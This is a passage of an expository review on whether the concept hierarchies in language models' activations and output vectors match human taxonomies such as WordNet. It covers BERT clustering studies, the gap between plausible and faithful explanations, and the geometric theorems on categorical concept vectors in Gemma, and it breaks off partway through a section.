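# Do the concept hierarchies inside language models match human categories?

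## Taxonomies, model activations, and what plausible and faithful mean

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. It represents words as long lists of numbers, and these lists often form a familiar hierarchy. The numbers for *dog*, for example, lie within a group for mammals, which lies within a larger group for animals. This hierarchy emerges from training on text, without anyone programming it in, and it resembles the way people have long classified the same things in dictionaries and zoology. Finding it might mean that researchers have explained the model, or only that they have recognised their own categories in it.

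### WordNet

A taxonomy is a set of categories that people have arranged from broad to narrow. Most research on this question compares models with WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) explain in *Introduction to WordNet* that it organises words by meaning, not by spelling as an ordinary dictionary does. Its unit is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning. A word with two meanings belongs to two synsets, so *board* appears once with *plank* and once with *committee*. They count some 70,100 synsets, and later editions of WordNet have more.

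Links join the synsets to one another. The *is-a* link, the relevant one here, runs from a narrower category (the child) to a broader one (the parent). Miller and colleagues test for it by asking whether native English speakers accept a sentence of the form "an x is a kind of y". Speakers accept that a maple is a kind of tree and that a tree is a kind of plant, so *maple* links to *tree* and *tree* to *plant*. A child inherits whatever is true of its parent and adds at least one feature of its own. The links upward from *canary* lead to *finch*, then *passerine*, *bird*, *vertebrate* and *animal*.

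Miller and colleagues meant the nouns to form a tree in the mathematical sense, with every synset under one parent, and they say that a noun "normally" has only one. But in WordNet 3.0 the synset for *dog* has two parents, *canine* and *domestic animal*, and both links make sense. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025) describes WordNet 3.1 as a rooted directed acyclic graph, in which all links lead up towards one top category and never form a loop, but a synset may have several routes to the top.

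Many analyses need a tree in which each concept has only one parent, so researchers trim WordNet to fit. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) keep the parent that places each noun deepest in the hierarchy, then remove the words they cannot use and reconnect the rest. Under that rule, *dog* would keep *canine*, because the path through carnivores and mammals is longer, and would lose *domestic animal*. A model that grouped dogs with cows and hens would then look mistaken, even though untrimmed WordNet contains the category *domestic animal*.

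WordNet's depth is also uneven, so two steps in one part of the taxonomy may be a much bigger jump in meaning than two steps in another. *Trust Evaluation using an Improved Context Similarity Measurement* (2014), a paper on online shopping, reports that *mouse* and *keyboard* are at different depths in WordNet, although every electronics shop puts them on the same level.

WordNet also assumes a theory of human memory that was disputed from the start. Miller and colleagues recount a 1969 experiment by Collins and Quillian in which people took less time to confirm that a canary can sing than that it can fly, and less time to confirm that it can fly than that it has skin, as if they had to climb from canary to bird to animal to find the answer. Later experiments fitted the theory badly. For example, people confirm that a robin is a bird more quickly than they confirm that an ostrich is, although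 both are linked to *bird* in the same way. Many psychologists concluded that memory for nouns is not organised as a hierarchy of this kind. WordNet's makers kept the assumption and suggested that reaction times reflect how people use words rather than what the words mean. That may be right, but it means WordNet is one considered proposal about how people organise nouns rather than a record of what people in general think.

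### Activations, unembedding vectors and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. This list is a vector, which one can picture as a point, or an arrow to that point, in a space with one dimension for each number. Activations in Gemma 2B, a small Google model that appears in several of the experiments, have 2,048 dimensions.

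The last activation has to become a prediction. For this the output layer holds one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector. The model multiplies the activation and the unembedding vector number by number and adds up the products, which gives the token a score. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, writes the whole step as

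Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where λ(x) is the final activation for the text x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the candidate token y. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. An activation depends on the text that came before. An unembedding vector never changes once training is over.

An invented model with four tokens and two dimensions shows how a concept can be a direction. After the words "I have a", the model's activation is (0, 1). The unembedding vector for *dog* is (2, 1), so the score for *dog* is 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1. Adding (1, 0) to the activation makes it (1, 1), which raises the score for *dog* to 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3.

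| Token | Unembedding vector | Probability at activation (0, 1) | Probability at activation (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | 44% | 78% |
| tiger | (2, −1) | 6% | 10% |
| sofa | (0, 1) | 44% | 10% |
| cloud | (0, −1) | 6% | 1% |

The combined probability of the two animals rises from 50% to 88%, while that of the two things found in a house, *dog* and *sofa*, stays at 88%. The step (1, 0) makes the next word more likely to be an animal and changes nothing else, so it is reasonable to call it the direction for "is an animal". Xiong's formal definition likewise requires that a step along the direction raise the probability of the attribute and leave the probabilities of unrelated attributes unchanged. A concept vector is a researcher's estimate of such a direction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) generalizes this idea by writing an activation as the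 sum of the vectors for all the concepts it encodes.

This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to a 2013 finding that the step from *king* to *queen* in word vectors was roughly the same as the step from *man* to *woman*. The hypothesis holds for only some concepts. Models tend to lay out the days of the week in a circle, for example, which no single direction can capture. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim has a definite meaning only once a researcher has specified the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the test data, so evidence about one layer of Gemma applies only to that layer.

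Xiong notes that, under the formula, one can stretch and rotate the unembedding vectors and make the opposite adjustment to the activations without changing any predicted probability. Stretching changes angles, so the model's output doesn't determine whether the vectors for two concepts are at right angles. That depends partly on the coordinates the analyst picks, and the analyst needs a reason for picking them.

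A single direction gives one category. To get a hierarchy, researchers need some relation between categories that they can read as "is a kind of", and they look for it in four main ways:

- Clustering joins the most similar vectors into groups, then joins the groups, until everything hangs from one tree.
- Fitted concept vectors, the method of Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give each category an estimated vector, such as one for "is an animal", and the researchers then examine the angles between parents and children.
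- Learned child-to-parent maps, which Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, use, are functions fitted to carry the vector for a child such as Osaka to the vector for its parent, Japan.
- Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features, supply features that researchers can then sort from general to specific.

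Clustering needs only the list of words, while fitted concept vectors and child-to-parent maps also need the human categories as input. These last two methods can therefore show that the model's vectors are compatible with those categories, but they cannot find categories that researchers did not supply.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A hierarchy recovered from a model is a kind of explanation, and research on explanations distinguishes two qualities, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives nearly the same definitions, calling an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and faithful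 if it accurately represents the model's reasoning.

Agarwal and colleagues discuss the explanations that models write for their own answers, rather than vectors or taxonomies, but one of their examples clearly shows the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. A model has to say whether it is plausible that the footballer David Silva took a throw-in. It says yes, because throw-ins are common and Silva is skilful on the ball. When the experimenters swap the order of the two answer options, the model says it is implausible, because midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Either explanation would satisfy a casual reader, but neither mentions the order of the options, which is the only thing that changed.

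Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so anyone who looks long enough will find a case where it is wrong. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful.

Neither plausibility nor faithfulness is defined by agreement with WordNet, though a good match is easily mistaken for both. Taxonomy agreement measures how well two structures match, so it can be high even if no reader finds anything convincing. For instance, *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) measures how similar the model's vectors are for pairs of concepts and compares the result with how close the same concepts are in WordNet.

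Agreement and plausibility usually go together because people made the taxonomy, but they can differ. WordNet places *cat* above both *big cat* and *house cat*, though Miller and colleagues concede that for most people the word primarily means the house cat. A hierarchy that put *cat* beside *dog* and *hamster* as a household pet would score lower against the trimmed taxonomy but strike most people as natural.

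A hierarchy can also be faithful to a model but disagree with human categories. If a model treats whales as fish, and continues sentences about whales with gills and scales, a faithful hierarchy has to put *whale* under *fish*. It will then score worse against WordNet. Jacovi and Goldberg warn more generally against judging faithfulness by human-supplied answers, since an explanation should cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

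### Describing an arrangement and showing its use

Calling a hierarchy in a model's vectors "faithful" can mean that it correctly describes how the vectors are arranged, or that the model uses that arrangement to produce its output. This distinction is made for this report and does not come from Jacovi and Goldberg or from Agarwal and colleagues. They define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning, so only the claim about use would fully meet their definitions. This report still considers the claim about arrangement separately because most of the experiments test it.

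The invented model from before shows how a correct description of a model's activations can fail to explain its predictions. Suppose we add a third number to each activation, 5 when the current word is an animal and −5 when it is not, and add a third number of 0 to all four unembedding vectors. Clustering the activations will now separate the animals from everything else, which correctly describes how the activations are arranged. But the third number is multiplied by 0 in every score, so the model would make exactly the same predictions without it.

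In real models, an activation in a middle layer passes through many more steps before it reaches the output, and some of those steps may respond to the arrangement while others may not. In the output layer, the unembedding vectors enter every score directly. The model needs these vectors to run, but the hierarchical pattern among them may either contribute to the computation or be a by-product of something else, such as which words tend to appear together in text. Nava and Wyart argue that it is a by-product.

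In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), researchers further trained OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on text that conveyed a taxonomy of their own. Clustering the model's vectors after this training recovered the whole taxonomy without error. Clustering the vectors from before the training did not, so the clustering procedure had not created the tree by itself. This is about as firm as evidence about arrangement gets, but clustering alone doesn't show what the model does with the tree.

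To test whether a model uses the arrangement, researchers need an intervention, which means changing an activation on purpose and observing what happens to the output. Sakata and colleagues report "Accuracy", the share of cases in which they can read the right parent from a child's activation, and "Causality", the share in which editing the activation makes a different parent more probable in the output than the original one. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the largest of their four models, Accuracy is 0.80 and Causality is 0.12. High Accuracy therefore does not guarantee high Causality. The model may still use the arrangement, since an edit can also fail because it is too weak or slightly off target.

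The vision-and-language paper points to the same conclusion by comparing language models with versions that received further training on images. The two versions arrange concepts almost identically (a similarity of at least 0.95 in every direct comparison), but according to the paper's title, the extra training helps the model use its knowledge of categories. If that is right, two models can share an arrangement of concepts and use it differently.

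The table below gives invented examples of the four combinations of plausible or implausible and faithful or unfaithful. "Faithful" here has the stricter sense, which requires the model to use the hierarchy. Real cases will fall somewhere between these four.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The hierarchy puts dog under mammal under animal. Removing the animal direction from the activation for *dog* makes the model stop predicting words such as *paws* and *fur*. | The hierarchy puts dog under mammal under animal. Removing the animal direction changes no prediction, because no later layer responds to it. |
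| Not plausible | The hierarchy puts dog, mortgage and lawn under one parent that has no name in English. Moving an activation towards that parent reliably makes all three words more likely. | The hierarchy puts dog, Tuesday and gravel under one parent. The group disappears when the researchers cluster a second sample of text, and editing along it has no effect. |

The two plausible cells contain the same hierarchy, so a comparison with WordNet would give both the same score.

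## Clusters of BERT's word representations compared with WordNet

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used clustering because it doesn't require predefined human categories. They objected that earlier studies looked only for categories linguists had already defined, such as parts of speech, and so could not find any that the model had formed itself. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in words hidden in a sentence rather than by predicting the next word. It is tiny by today's standards, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation.

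Dalvi and colleagues checked BERT's clusters both with people and against WordNet. People judged 87.1% of the clusters they saw to be meaningful, but only 3.9% of the clusters matched a WordNet category.

### From news text to 1,000 clusters

Dalvi and colleagues drew 250,000 random sentences from news articles, containing about 5 million tokens, and kept about 210,000 of them. They dropped grammatical words such as *the* and *of*, words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. The last exclusion left rare words and many names, and it probably removed *dog*, which almost certainly occurs more than ten times in 250,000 news sentences. They had to reduce the number of tokens because the clustering compares every pair of vectors, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of vectors. Clustering 200,000 vectors takes about 400 gigabytes.

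They then ran the sentences through BERT and kept the activation vector of each remaining word at the embedding layer and at every layer after it. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. Each occurrence of a word has its own vector, so *bank* in a story about money and *bank* in a story about a flood can end up in different clusters.

Agglomerative clustering starts with every occurrence in a cluster of its own and keeps joining two clusters until the chosen number is left. Ward's criterion decides which two. It picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the points and the mean of their cluster. For clusters A and B, with |A| and |B| members, the added amount is

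cost(A, B) = |A| × |B| / (|A| + |B|) × (distance between the two means)².

Suppose each word had one number instead of 768: *dog* 0, *cat* 1, *salmon* 4, *Paris* 10 and *Rome* 12. The merges would then go as follows.

| Step | Merge | Cost | Clusters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog with cat | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | Paris with Rome | 2.0 | 3 |
| 3 | dog and cat with salmon | 8.2 | 2 |
| 4 | the three animals with the two cities | 104.5 | 1 |

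Stopping at two clusters separates the animals from the cities. Stopping at three leaves *salmon* by itself, and its sibling, the cluster it would join next, contains *dog* and *cat*. The procedure would also produce a tree from five random numbers, so getting a tree is not evidence that the words form a hierarchy.

Dalvi and colleagues used 1,000 clusters for each layer, with an average of about 210 tokens per cluster. The two standard rules for choosing the number of clusters didn't produce a reliable number, so they chose one that worked without producing many clusters that had more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words.

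### The human judgments

Three annotators looked at 279 clusters, picked at random from the 1,000 in BERT's final layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, with the sentences the words came from, and judged whether it was meaningful and whether it would still be meaningful if merged with its sibling. They could answer yes, no or "don't know" to each question. When they answered yes, they named the group, either by choosing a label from a list that started empty or by adding a new one.

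After settling their disagreements, the annotators judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. They answered the second question only in the 187 cases where the software had a sibling cluster to show, and judged 142 of those merged groups (75.9%) meaningful. One of these was a group of decimal numbers that combined a cluster of percentages with a cluster of sums of money.

Only the second question concerns the hierarchy, and it covers just one step up from the clusters. Joining 1,000 clusters into a single tree takes 999 merges, and the annotators judged at most 187 of them. Nobody checked the upper branches, where one would look for a category like *mammal* under *animal*.

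Dalvi and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, which is usually called substantial agreement. Raw agreement on the first question was about 92%, but because 87% of the answers were yes, two people answering independently would agree about 78% of the time by chance. The kappas are also probably a little high, because they compare each annotator with the final answer, which that annotator helped to settle, instead of comparing the annotators with one another.

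The definition of "meaningful" was broad. Any shared property of meaning, grammar, word form or spelling was enough, so a cluster of words beginning with *anti-* would pass. The annotators also didn't judge random groups of words for comparison, so the 87.1% has no baseline. I expect very few random groups of 200 words would pass, but the rate for small groups could be higher.

The annotators produced 174 labels, 152 of them about meaning. Many are hierarchical, such as *semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey*. Dalvi and colleagues then built a larger resource, the BERT ConceptNet dataset, by training a classifier to assign new words to the labelled clusters from their activations. They kept only assignments made with at least 97% confidence, which gave them labels for 997,195 words in 2 million further sentences. Before they added the confidence rule, 75% of the classifier's assignments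 on held-out data were correct. These results confirm that the clusters occupy recognisable regions of BERT's space, but they don't show whether the clusters' names are right, since no person checked the million labels.

### The match with ready-made categories

Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 final-layer clusters with existing schemes, without using human judges. A cluster matches a scheme if at least 90% of its tokens have the same label in that scheme, and it can match more than one scheme.

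| Scheme | Clusters matched |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech (singular noun, cardinal number) | 29.7% |
| Capitalisation | 22.9% |
| Semantic tags (person, place, quantity) | 9.6% |
| Detailed grammatical categories (CCG) | 8.7% |
| Position in a phrase | 6.3% |
| WordNet | 3.9% |
| First word of a sentence | 3.5% |
| Shared strings of letters | 2.0% |
| LIWC, a set of word lists from psychology | 1.5% |
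| Shared suffix | 0.5% |

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, turned this rule into a general agreement measure and applied it to seven models. For a cluster C and a human category H, the rule is

|C ∩ H| / |C| ≥ 0.9.

(The printed formula divides by the size of the human category instead, which would require one cluster to hold 90% of all nouns. The paper's worked example fits only the version above.) The measure ignores how much of the human category a cluster covers. A cluster of twenty kitchen tools matches *artifact* if nearly all of its members are artifacts, even though it contains only a tiny fraction of all artifacts.

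Sajjad and colleagues used only WordNet's broadest groupings, such as *food*, *plant* and *person*, of which there are 26 for nouns. The examples in Dalvi and colleagues carry the same kind of label. Neither study compared the tree of clusters with WordNet's chains of is-a links, such as the one from *canary* up to *animal*. The 3.9% is therefore the share of clusters that fall inside a broad grouping, and does not measure how closely BERT's hierarchy resembles WordNet's.

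### Why people approve clusters that match nothing

Broad groupings should be easy to match, so 3.9% still needs explaining. The 90% threshold could explain it, but limited evidence suggests that the exact value may not matter much. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) clustered the activations of CodeBERT, a model of programming code, and compared 350 clusters with syntactic labels. It found 332 matches at a threshold of 85%, 328 at 90% and 314 at 95%. However, programming syntax is much more regular than English vocabulary, and nobody has published the same check for BERT and WordNet.

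The breadth of the labels matters more. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. One cluster contained singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. It had matched no part-of-speech tag because singular and plural nouns have different tags, and no WordNet category because *food* and *plant* are separate there. A person can easily make sense of this cluster, and the annotators' list includes the label *food_and_plant*.

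The score also depends on the number of clusters. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster that contains only *good* and *great*, which matches "adjective" automatically. With 210,000 clusters of one token each, every token with a label would count as a perfect match, and with a single cluster nothing would match. They found similar layer-by-layer trends with 600 and 1,000 clusters, so the trends seem reliable. But a percentage means little without the number of clusters, and later studies have used from 350 to 1,000.

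I suspect the choice of words accounts for a good deal of the low WordNet figure. For example, a cluster of footballers' surnames cannot match WordNet if WordNet doesn't contain them. Sajjad and colleagues kept words that occurred at least ten times, nearly the reverse of Dalvi and colleagues' selection, and found that between 11% and 21% of clusters matched WordNet, depending on the model. When they tried a sample of rarer words like the one Dalvi and colleagues had used, the WordNet pattern shifted slightly, which they attributed to the many proper nouns. However, their percentages are averages over all layers, while the 3.9% is for the final layer alone, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the gap comes from the words and how much from the layer.

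The annotators could also invent a label after seeing the cluster, so the label was bound to fit fairly well, as a ready-made category might not. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a cluster grouped by accidents of wording can still get a confident name that no person would have reached independently. The kappas above don't rule this out, because they measure agreement on the yes-or-no answers, not on the names. A better test would give the words to new people and see whether they arrive at the same name, or give them the name and see whether they pick out the same words. The annotators rejected 36 clusters, so they weren't approving everything, but 87.1% is best read as the share of clusters for which people could find some description.

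### Categories a taxonomy lacks

Some clusters make sense to people even though no standard taxonomy has them. Dalvi and colleagues report that BERT separated animals into land, sea and flying groups, although their published list of labels has entries only for the first two. Zoology instead groups dolphins with dogs rather than with cod. Most people would find land, sea and air a natural way to sort animals, and in a news story about fishing it may well be more useful than the zoological grouping. In the previous section's terms, the grouping is plausible but would lower taxonomy agreement in a comparison of the full trees. The 90% measure would not detect the disagreement, because a cluster of sea creatures fits inside WordNet's broad *animal* grouping.

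Another cluster put *Moms*, *Granny* and *Aunt* together with *housekeeper*, *Maid* and *Nanny*. In WordNet, mothers and aunts are relatives, maids are servants, and the closest category that includes both groups is *person*. The words in the cluster are linked by a stereotype about women's work. BERT even placed *housekeeping* near these words when it appeared in a headline about welfare staff whose "good housekeeping" had uncovered an error in benefit payments, although the headline didn't mention the sex of the staff. Dalvi and colleagues attribute the cluster to associations in BERT's training text.

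I think this is the most useful cluster in the study. If it describes BERT's activations correctly, an analysis that kept only the clusters matching a taxonomy would have discarded an accurate finding about the model, which somebody building a hiring tool would want to know about.

### Layers and other models

Because annotation is expensive, Dalvi and colleagues used only the automatic matches for the other layers. Many clusters in the embedding layer group words that share a string of letters, and such clusters become steadily rarer in later layers. Parts of speech and other grammatical categories match best in the middle and upper layers. WordNet categories, by contrast, match best in the embedding layer, and the match falls steadily after the middle of the network. The 3.9% therefore comes from a layer where the WordNet match is weak.

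Sajjad and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the good match in the lowest layers. WordNet groups words regardless of the sentences they appear in, and a word's vector in the embedding layer hardly depends on the sentence either. Higher layers mix in context, so the vectors for two uses of one word become less similar, and those for words that play similar roles in their sentences become more similar. If this explanation is right, the match reflects what BERT stores about words in isolation, before much processing.

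Across the seven models, the share of clusters that matched at least one of the human schemes ran from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R, a model trained on many languages. XLM-R splits words into small pieces, and many of its matches are clusters of words that share a string of letters, so its higher share doesn't show that it organises words more as people do. It also matched WordNet less well than several English-only models did. A higher share did not go with better performance either, since XLNet beats BERT on a standard set of language tests but matched the human schemes less.

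### After fine-tuning

In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) clustered the word representations of three models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They used 600 clusters per layer and a stricter threshold of 95%. After fine-tuning, the lower layers kept many of their old clusters, but the upper layers kept almost none.

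The clusters that replaced them depended on the task. After BERT was trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, fewer than 5% of the clusters in its final layers still matched a part of speech. The sentiment models instead developed clusters of words that came almost entirely from positive sentences or almost entirely from negative ones. After BERT was trained on part-of-speech tagging, more than 80% of the clusters in its final layers matched a part of speech, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the original model. A few hours of training on a different task can therefore raise BERT's agreement with a human scheme or nearly eliminate it, and a low score after such training may mean only that the model has lost distinctions the new task doesn't require.

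Durrani and colleagues then tested whether the new clusters were related to the models' answers. They took words from the most one-sided clusters and added them, one at a time, to the front of sentences with the opposite label. This flipped BERT's sentiment prediction in 41% to 45% of cases. For ALBERT, a related model trained to detect hate speech, adding a word from a toxic cluster caused it to label up to 91.5% of harmless sentences as toxic, while adding a word from a non-toxic cluster never caused it to label a toxic sentence as harmless.

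This shows that the models rely heavily on single words, but not that they use the clusters, because the experiment changed the text and not the activations. A word like *dreadful* would probably sway a sentiment model however the model arranged its vectors, and one could find such words by counting how often they appear in negative reviews. None of the clustering results in this section, by itself, tests whether a model uses its clusters.

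### Larger models and automatic labels

Since 2022, researchers have moved to larger models and begun using language models for much of the labelling. The larger models have made hierarchies harder to study. When Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried hierarchical clustering on Qwen2.5 3B in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, it needed 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens and failed beyond that. Their own method, which learns a few hundred typical vectors and assigns each activation to the nearest, took about 2.5 gigabytes for 500,000 tokens. Sharma and colleagues switched to K-means, which also assigns points to the nearest centre and needs fewer computing resources than hierarchical clustering. Both methods can still find categories people recognise, but they produce a flat list of groups with no parents or siblings, so neither can repeat the part of the original study that dealt with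 hierarchy, the question about merging siblings.

Automatic labelling seems to work well, although it has been checked only lightly. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o name clusters of code tokens. When it wasn't shown the surrounding code, it made mistakes, such as calling "<" an opening bracket where the symbol marked a constraint on a type. After the prompts were improved, a single expert judged 95.8% of its labels acceptable and 83.2% of its labels for meaning better than the ones human annotators had written.

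Yu and colleagues also replaced the human judges, using three language models to rank the clusters from each method by how well they fitted the output of the model under study, over 600 test cases. Their own method came first in 8 of 12 settings and hierarchical clustering in 3. But these rankings are weak evidence that the clusters are plausible, because a language model trained on much the same text as the model under study may rate that model's groupings as more natural than a person would. In a separate test of whether the clusters mattered to the output, Yu and colleagues removed a cluster's direction from an activation.

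*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) probably takes the most careful approach so far to naming clusters. It uses Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, to name each cluster from its most frequent tokens, four example sentences and the model's most frequent next-word predictions. The study treats the names as "hypotheses for inspection" and keeps them out of the calculations that find and score the clusters, so a persuasive name cannot inflate a cluster's score.

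## WordNet categories as vectors in Gemma's output layer

Dalvi and colleagues clustered first and then compared the clusters with WordNet. Park and colleagues started with WordNet categories and looked for a vector for each one in the output layer of Gemma 2B. They defined what such a vector must do, proved what angles it must make with other vectors if it exists, and then measured those angles in real models.

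### What a concept vector has to do

The argument starts from the first section's formula for the probability of the next word, in which λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) the unembedding vector of the token y. Comparing two tokens makes the formula simpler, because the total that normalises the probabilities cancels:

log [Pr(y₁ | x) / Pr(y₀ | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

The odds of *dog* versus *cat* therefore depend only on the activation and the difference between the two words' vectors.

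Park and colleagues treat a category as the set of tokens that belong to it. *Mammal* includes *dog*, *cats* and *Tiger*, and it is a child of *animal* because every token in it is also in *animal*. Xiong objects that this leaves out the attributes that make something a bird, such as having feathers and laying eggs, and proposes defining a concept by a set of attribute directions instead. Under Park and colleagues' definition, even a random subset of the animal words is a child of *animal*.

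Like the concept directions in the first section, the vector for "is an animal" must make the next word more likely to be an animal without affecting unrelated concepts. Park and colleagues also require that adding any positive multiple of the vector to any activation does not change the relative probabilities within the category, such as mammal versus bird or *dog* versus *cat*.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gave an earlier definition without this requirement. The requirement wasn't needed there because the definition covered contrasts that come in word pairs, such as *king* and *queen*, which have no subcategories. *Animal* does have subcategories, so a vector that promoted animals in general but also favoured mammals over birds would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

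The step (1, 0) in the invented four-word model from the first section passes this test because *dog* is 7.4 times as probable as *tiger* with or without the step. This ratio uses the unrounded probabilities.

### Whitening

Since a model's output doesn't settle the angles between its vectors, Park and colleagues convert every unembedding vector before measuring anything:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ).

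The formula subtracts the vocabulary's average vector, then whitens the space, which means rescaling it so that the vectors vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. Activations get the opposite rescaling, which turns λ(x) into ℓ(x). The model's predictions stay the same because the two rescalings cancel in the dot product, and subtracting the average shifts every token's score by the same amount, which cancels when the scores become probabilities.

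Multiplying the first number of every unembedding vector in the invented model by 10 and dividing the first number of every activation by 10 would change none of the model's probabilities. But measured from the average of the four words, *dog* and *tiger* would move from (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only about 11 degrees apart. Whitening gives a right angle in both versions, so whitened angles don't depend on which of the many equivalent coordinate systems a training run happened to produce.

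The lengths of concept vectors and the angles between them still depend on the analyst's choice of inner product, the rule for computing them. Park, Choe and Veitch wanted a "causal inner product", which puts concepts at right angles when they can vary independently, like a word's language and its gender. To estimate one, they assume that learning that a random word from the vocabulary is French gives almost no information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. That assumption rules out most inner products but leaves one free number for each dimension, or 2,048 for Gemma. Setting all these numbers to 1 gives whitening, and they say they have no principle for choosing particular values.

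A concept has one vector that changes it when added to an activation, and another that measures it, which is the difference between output vectors such as those of *queen* and *king*. These two vectors generally point in different directions in ordinary coordinates, but they point in the same direction under a causal inner product. The proofs also need this property, because it means that adding a vector v leaves a contrast unchanged exactly when v is at right angles to that contrast.

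### Every animal is equally an animal

Let v be a direction that meets the definition for *animal*. Adding v to an activation changes the log odds between *dog* and *cat* by v · (g(dog) − g(cat)). The definition requires these odds to stay the same, so this product is zero, and *dog* and *cat* have the same dot product with v. The same reasoning applies to any two animals and to any two words that are not animals. The odds of an animal over a non-animal must rise, so animals have a larger dot product with v than non-animals do.

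That leaves just two values for the entire vocabulary. Moving the origin, which never affects the predictions, sets the lower one to zero. This is Theorem 4 of Park and colleagues:

v · g(y) = b if y is an animal, and 0 if it is not.

In the invented model, (1, 0) has a dot product of 2 with both *dog* and *tiger* and 0 with both *sofa* and *cloud*.

The theorem requires every member of a category to belong to it to the same degree, so ostriches must be birds as much as robins are. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to meet this condition only approximately, with values scattered around b for members and 0 for non-members, but closely enough to keep the two groups apart.

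They also set the length of the concept vector to b. The definition fixes only a direction, since any positive multiple of v would also satisfy it, and subtracting one direction from another isn't meaningful until both have lengths. Once the lengths are set, bird minus mammal is a definite vector, and they show that it represents the contrast between the two.

### From subcategories to right angles

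Theorem 8(a) states that the parent vector is at right angles to the difference between the child and parent vectors. For example, the vector for *animal* is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for *mammal* and *animal*.

1. Take the vector for *mammal* minus the vector for *animal*. By Theorem 4, it has one dot product with every mammal, another, lower one with every other animal, and zero with everything else.
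2. Adding this difference to an activation therefore favours mammals over other animals, and does so equally for all mammals. It acts as the vector for the contrast between mammals and the remaining animals.
3. That contrast lies inside the category *animal*, so by definition adding the animal vector can't change it.
4. Under the causal inner product, leaving a contrast unchanged means being at right angles to it. The animal vector is thus at right angles to mammal minus animal.

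In two dimensions, the vector for *animal* could be (2, 0) and the vector for *mammal* (2, 2). The difference is (0, 2), and its dot product with the animal vector is zero. If *mammal* were (3, 2) instead, the difference would be (1, 2) and the dot product 2. Adding the animal vector would then favour mammals over birds, which would violate the definition.

Only step 4 depends on the choice of inner product. Theorem 4's pattern of two values would hold under any change of coordinates, but the right angles would not.

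The *bird* and *mammal* vectors contain the same *animal* component, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The resulting difference is at right angles to the *animal* vector, and also to the difference between the *animal* and *plant* vectors. The step from *organism* to *animal* is likewise at right angles to the step from *animal* to *mammal*.

Sibling categories form a simplex, the shape with the fewest corners for its dimension, such as a triangle for three siblings or a tetrahedron for four. The proof assumes that the model can give *mammal*, *bird* and *fish* any mixture of probabilities. If their three vectors lay on one line, moving along it could not make *fish* more likely without also changing the odds between *mammal* and *bird*. The vectors must therefore form a triangle, and because the animal vector is perpendicular to each side, it is perpendicular to the whole triangle.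 The proof does not require the siblings to be similar in meaning. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such shapes and right angles appear practically everywhere, a dispute the next section covers.

All these theorems assume that a vector meeting the definition exists, and they would hold for any model with this kind of output layer, whatever it had learned. Finding out whether Gemma has such vectors requires measurement.

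### Fitting the vectors

Park and colleagues turned each WordNet synset into a category containing every word in that synset or any synset below it. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the synsets with at least 50 words among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. This left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

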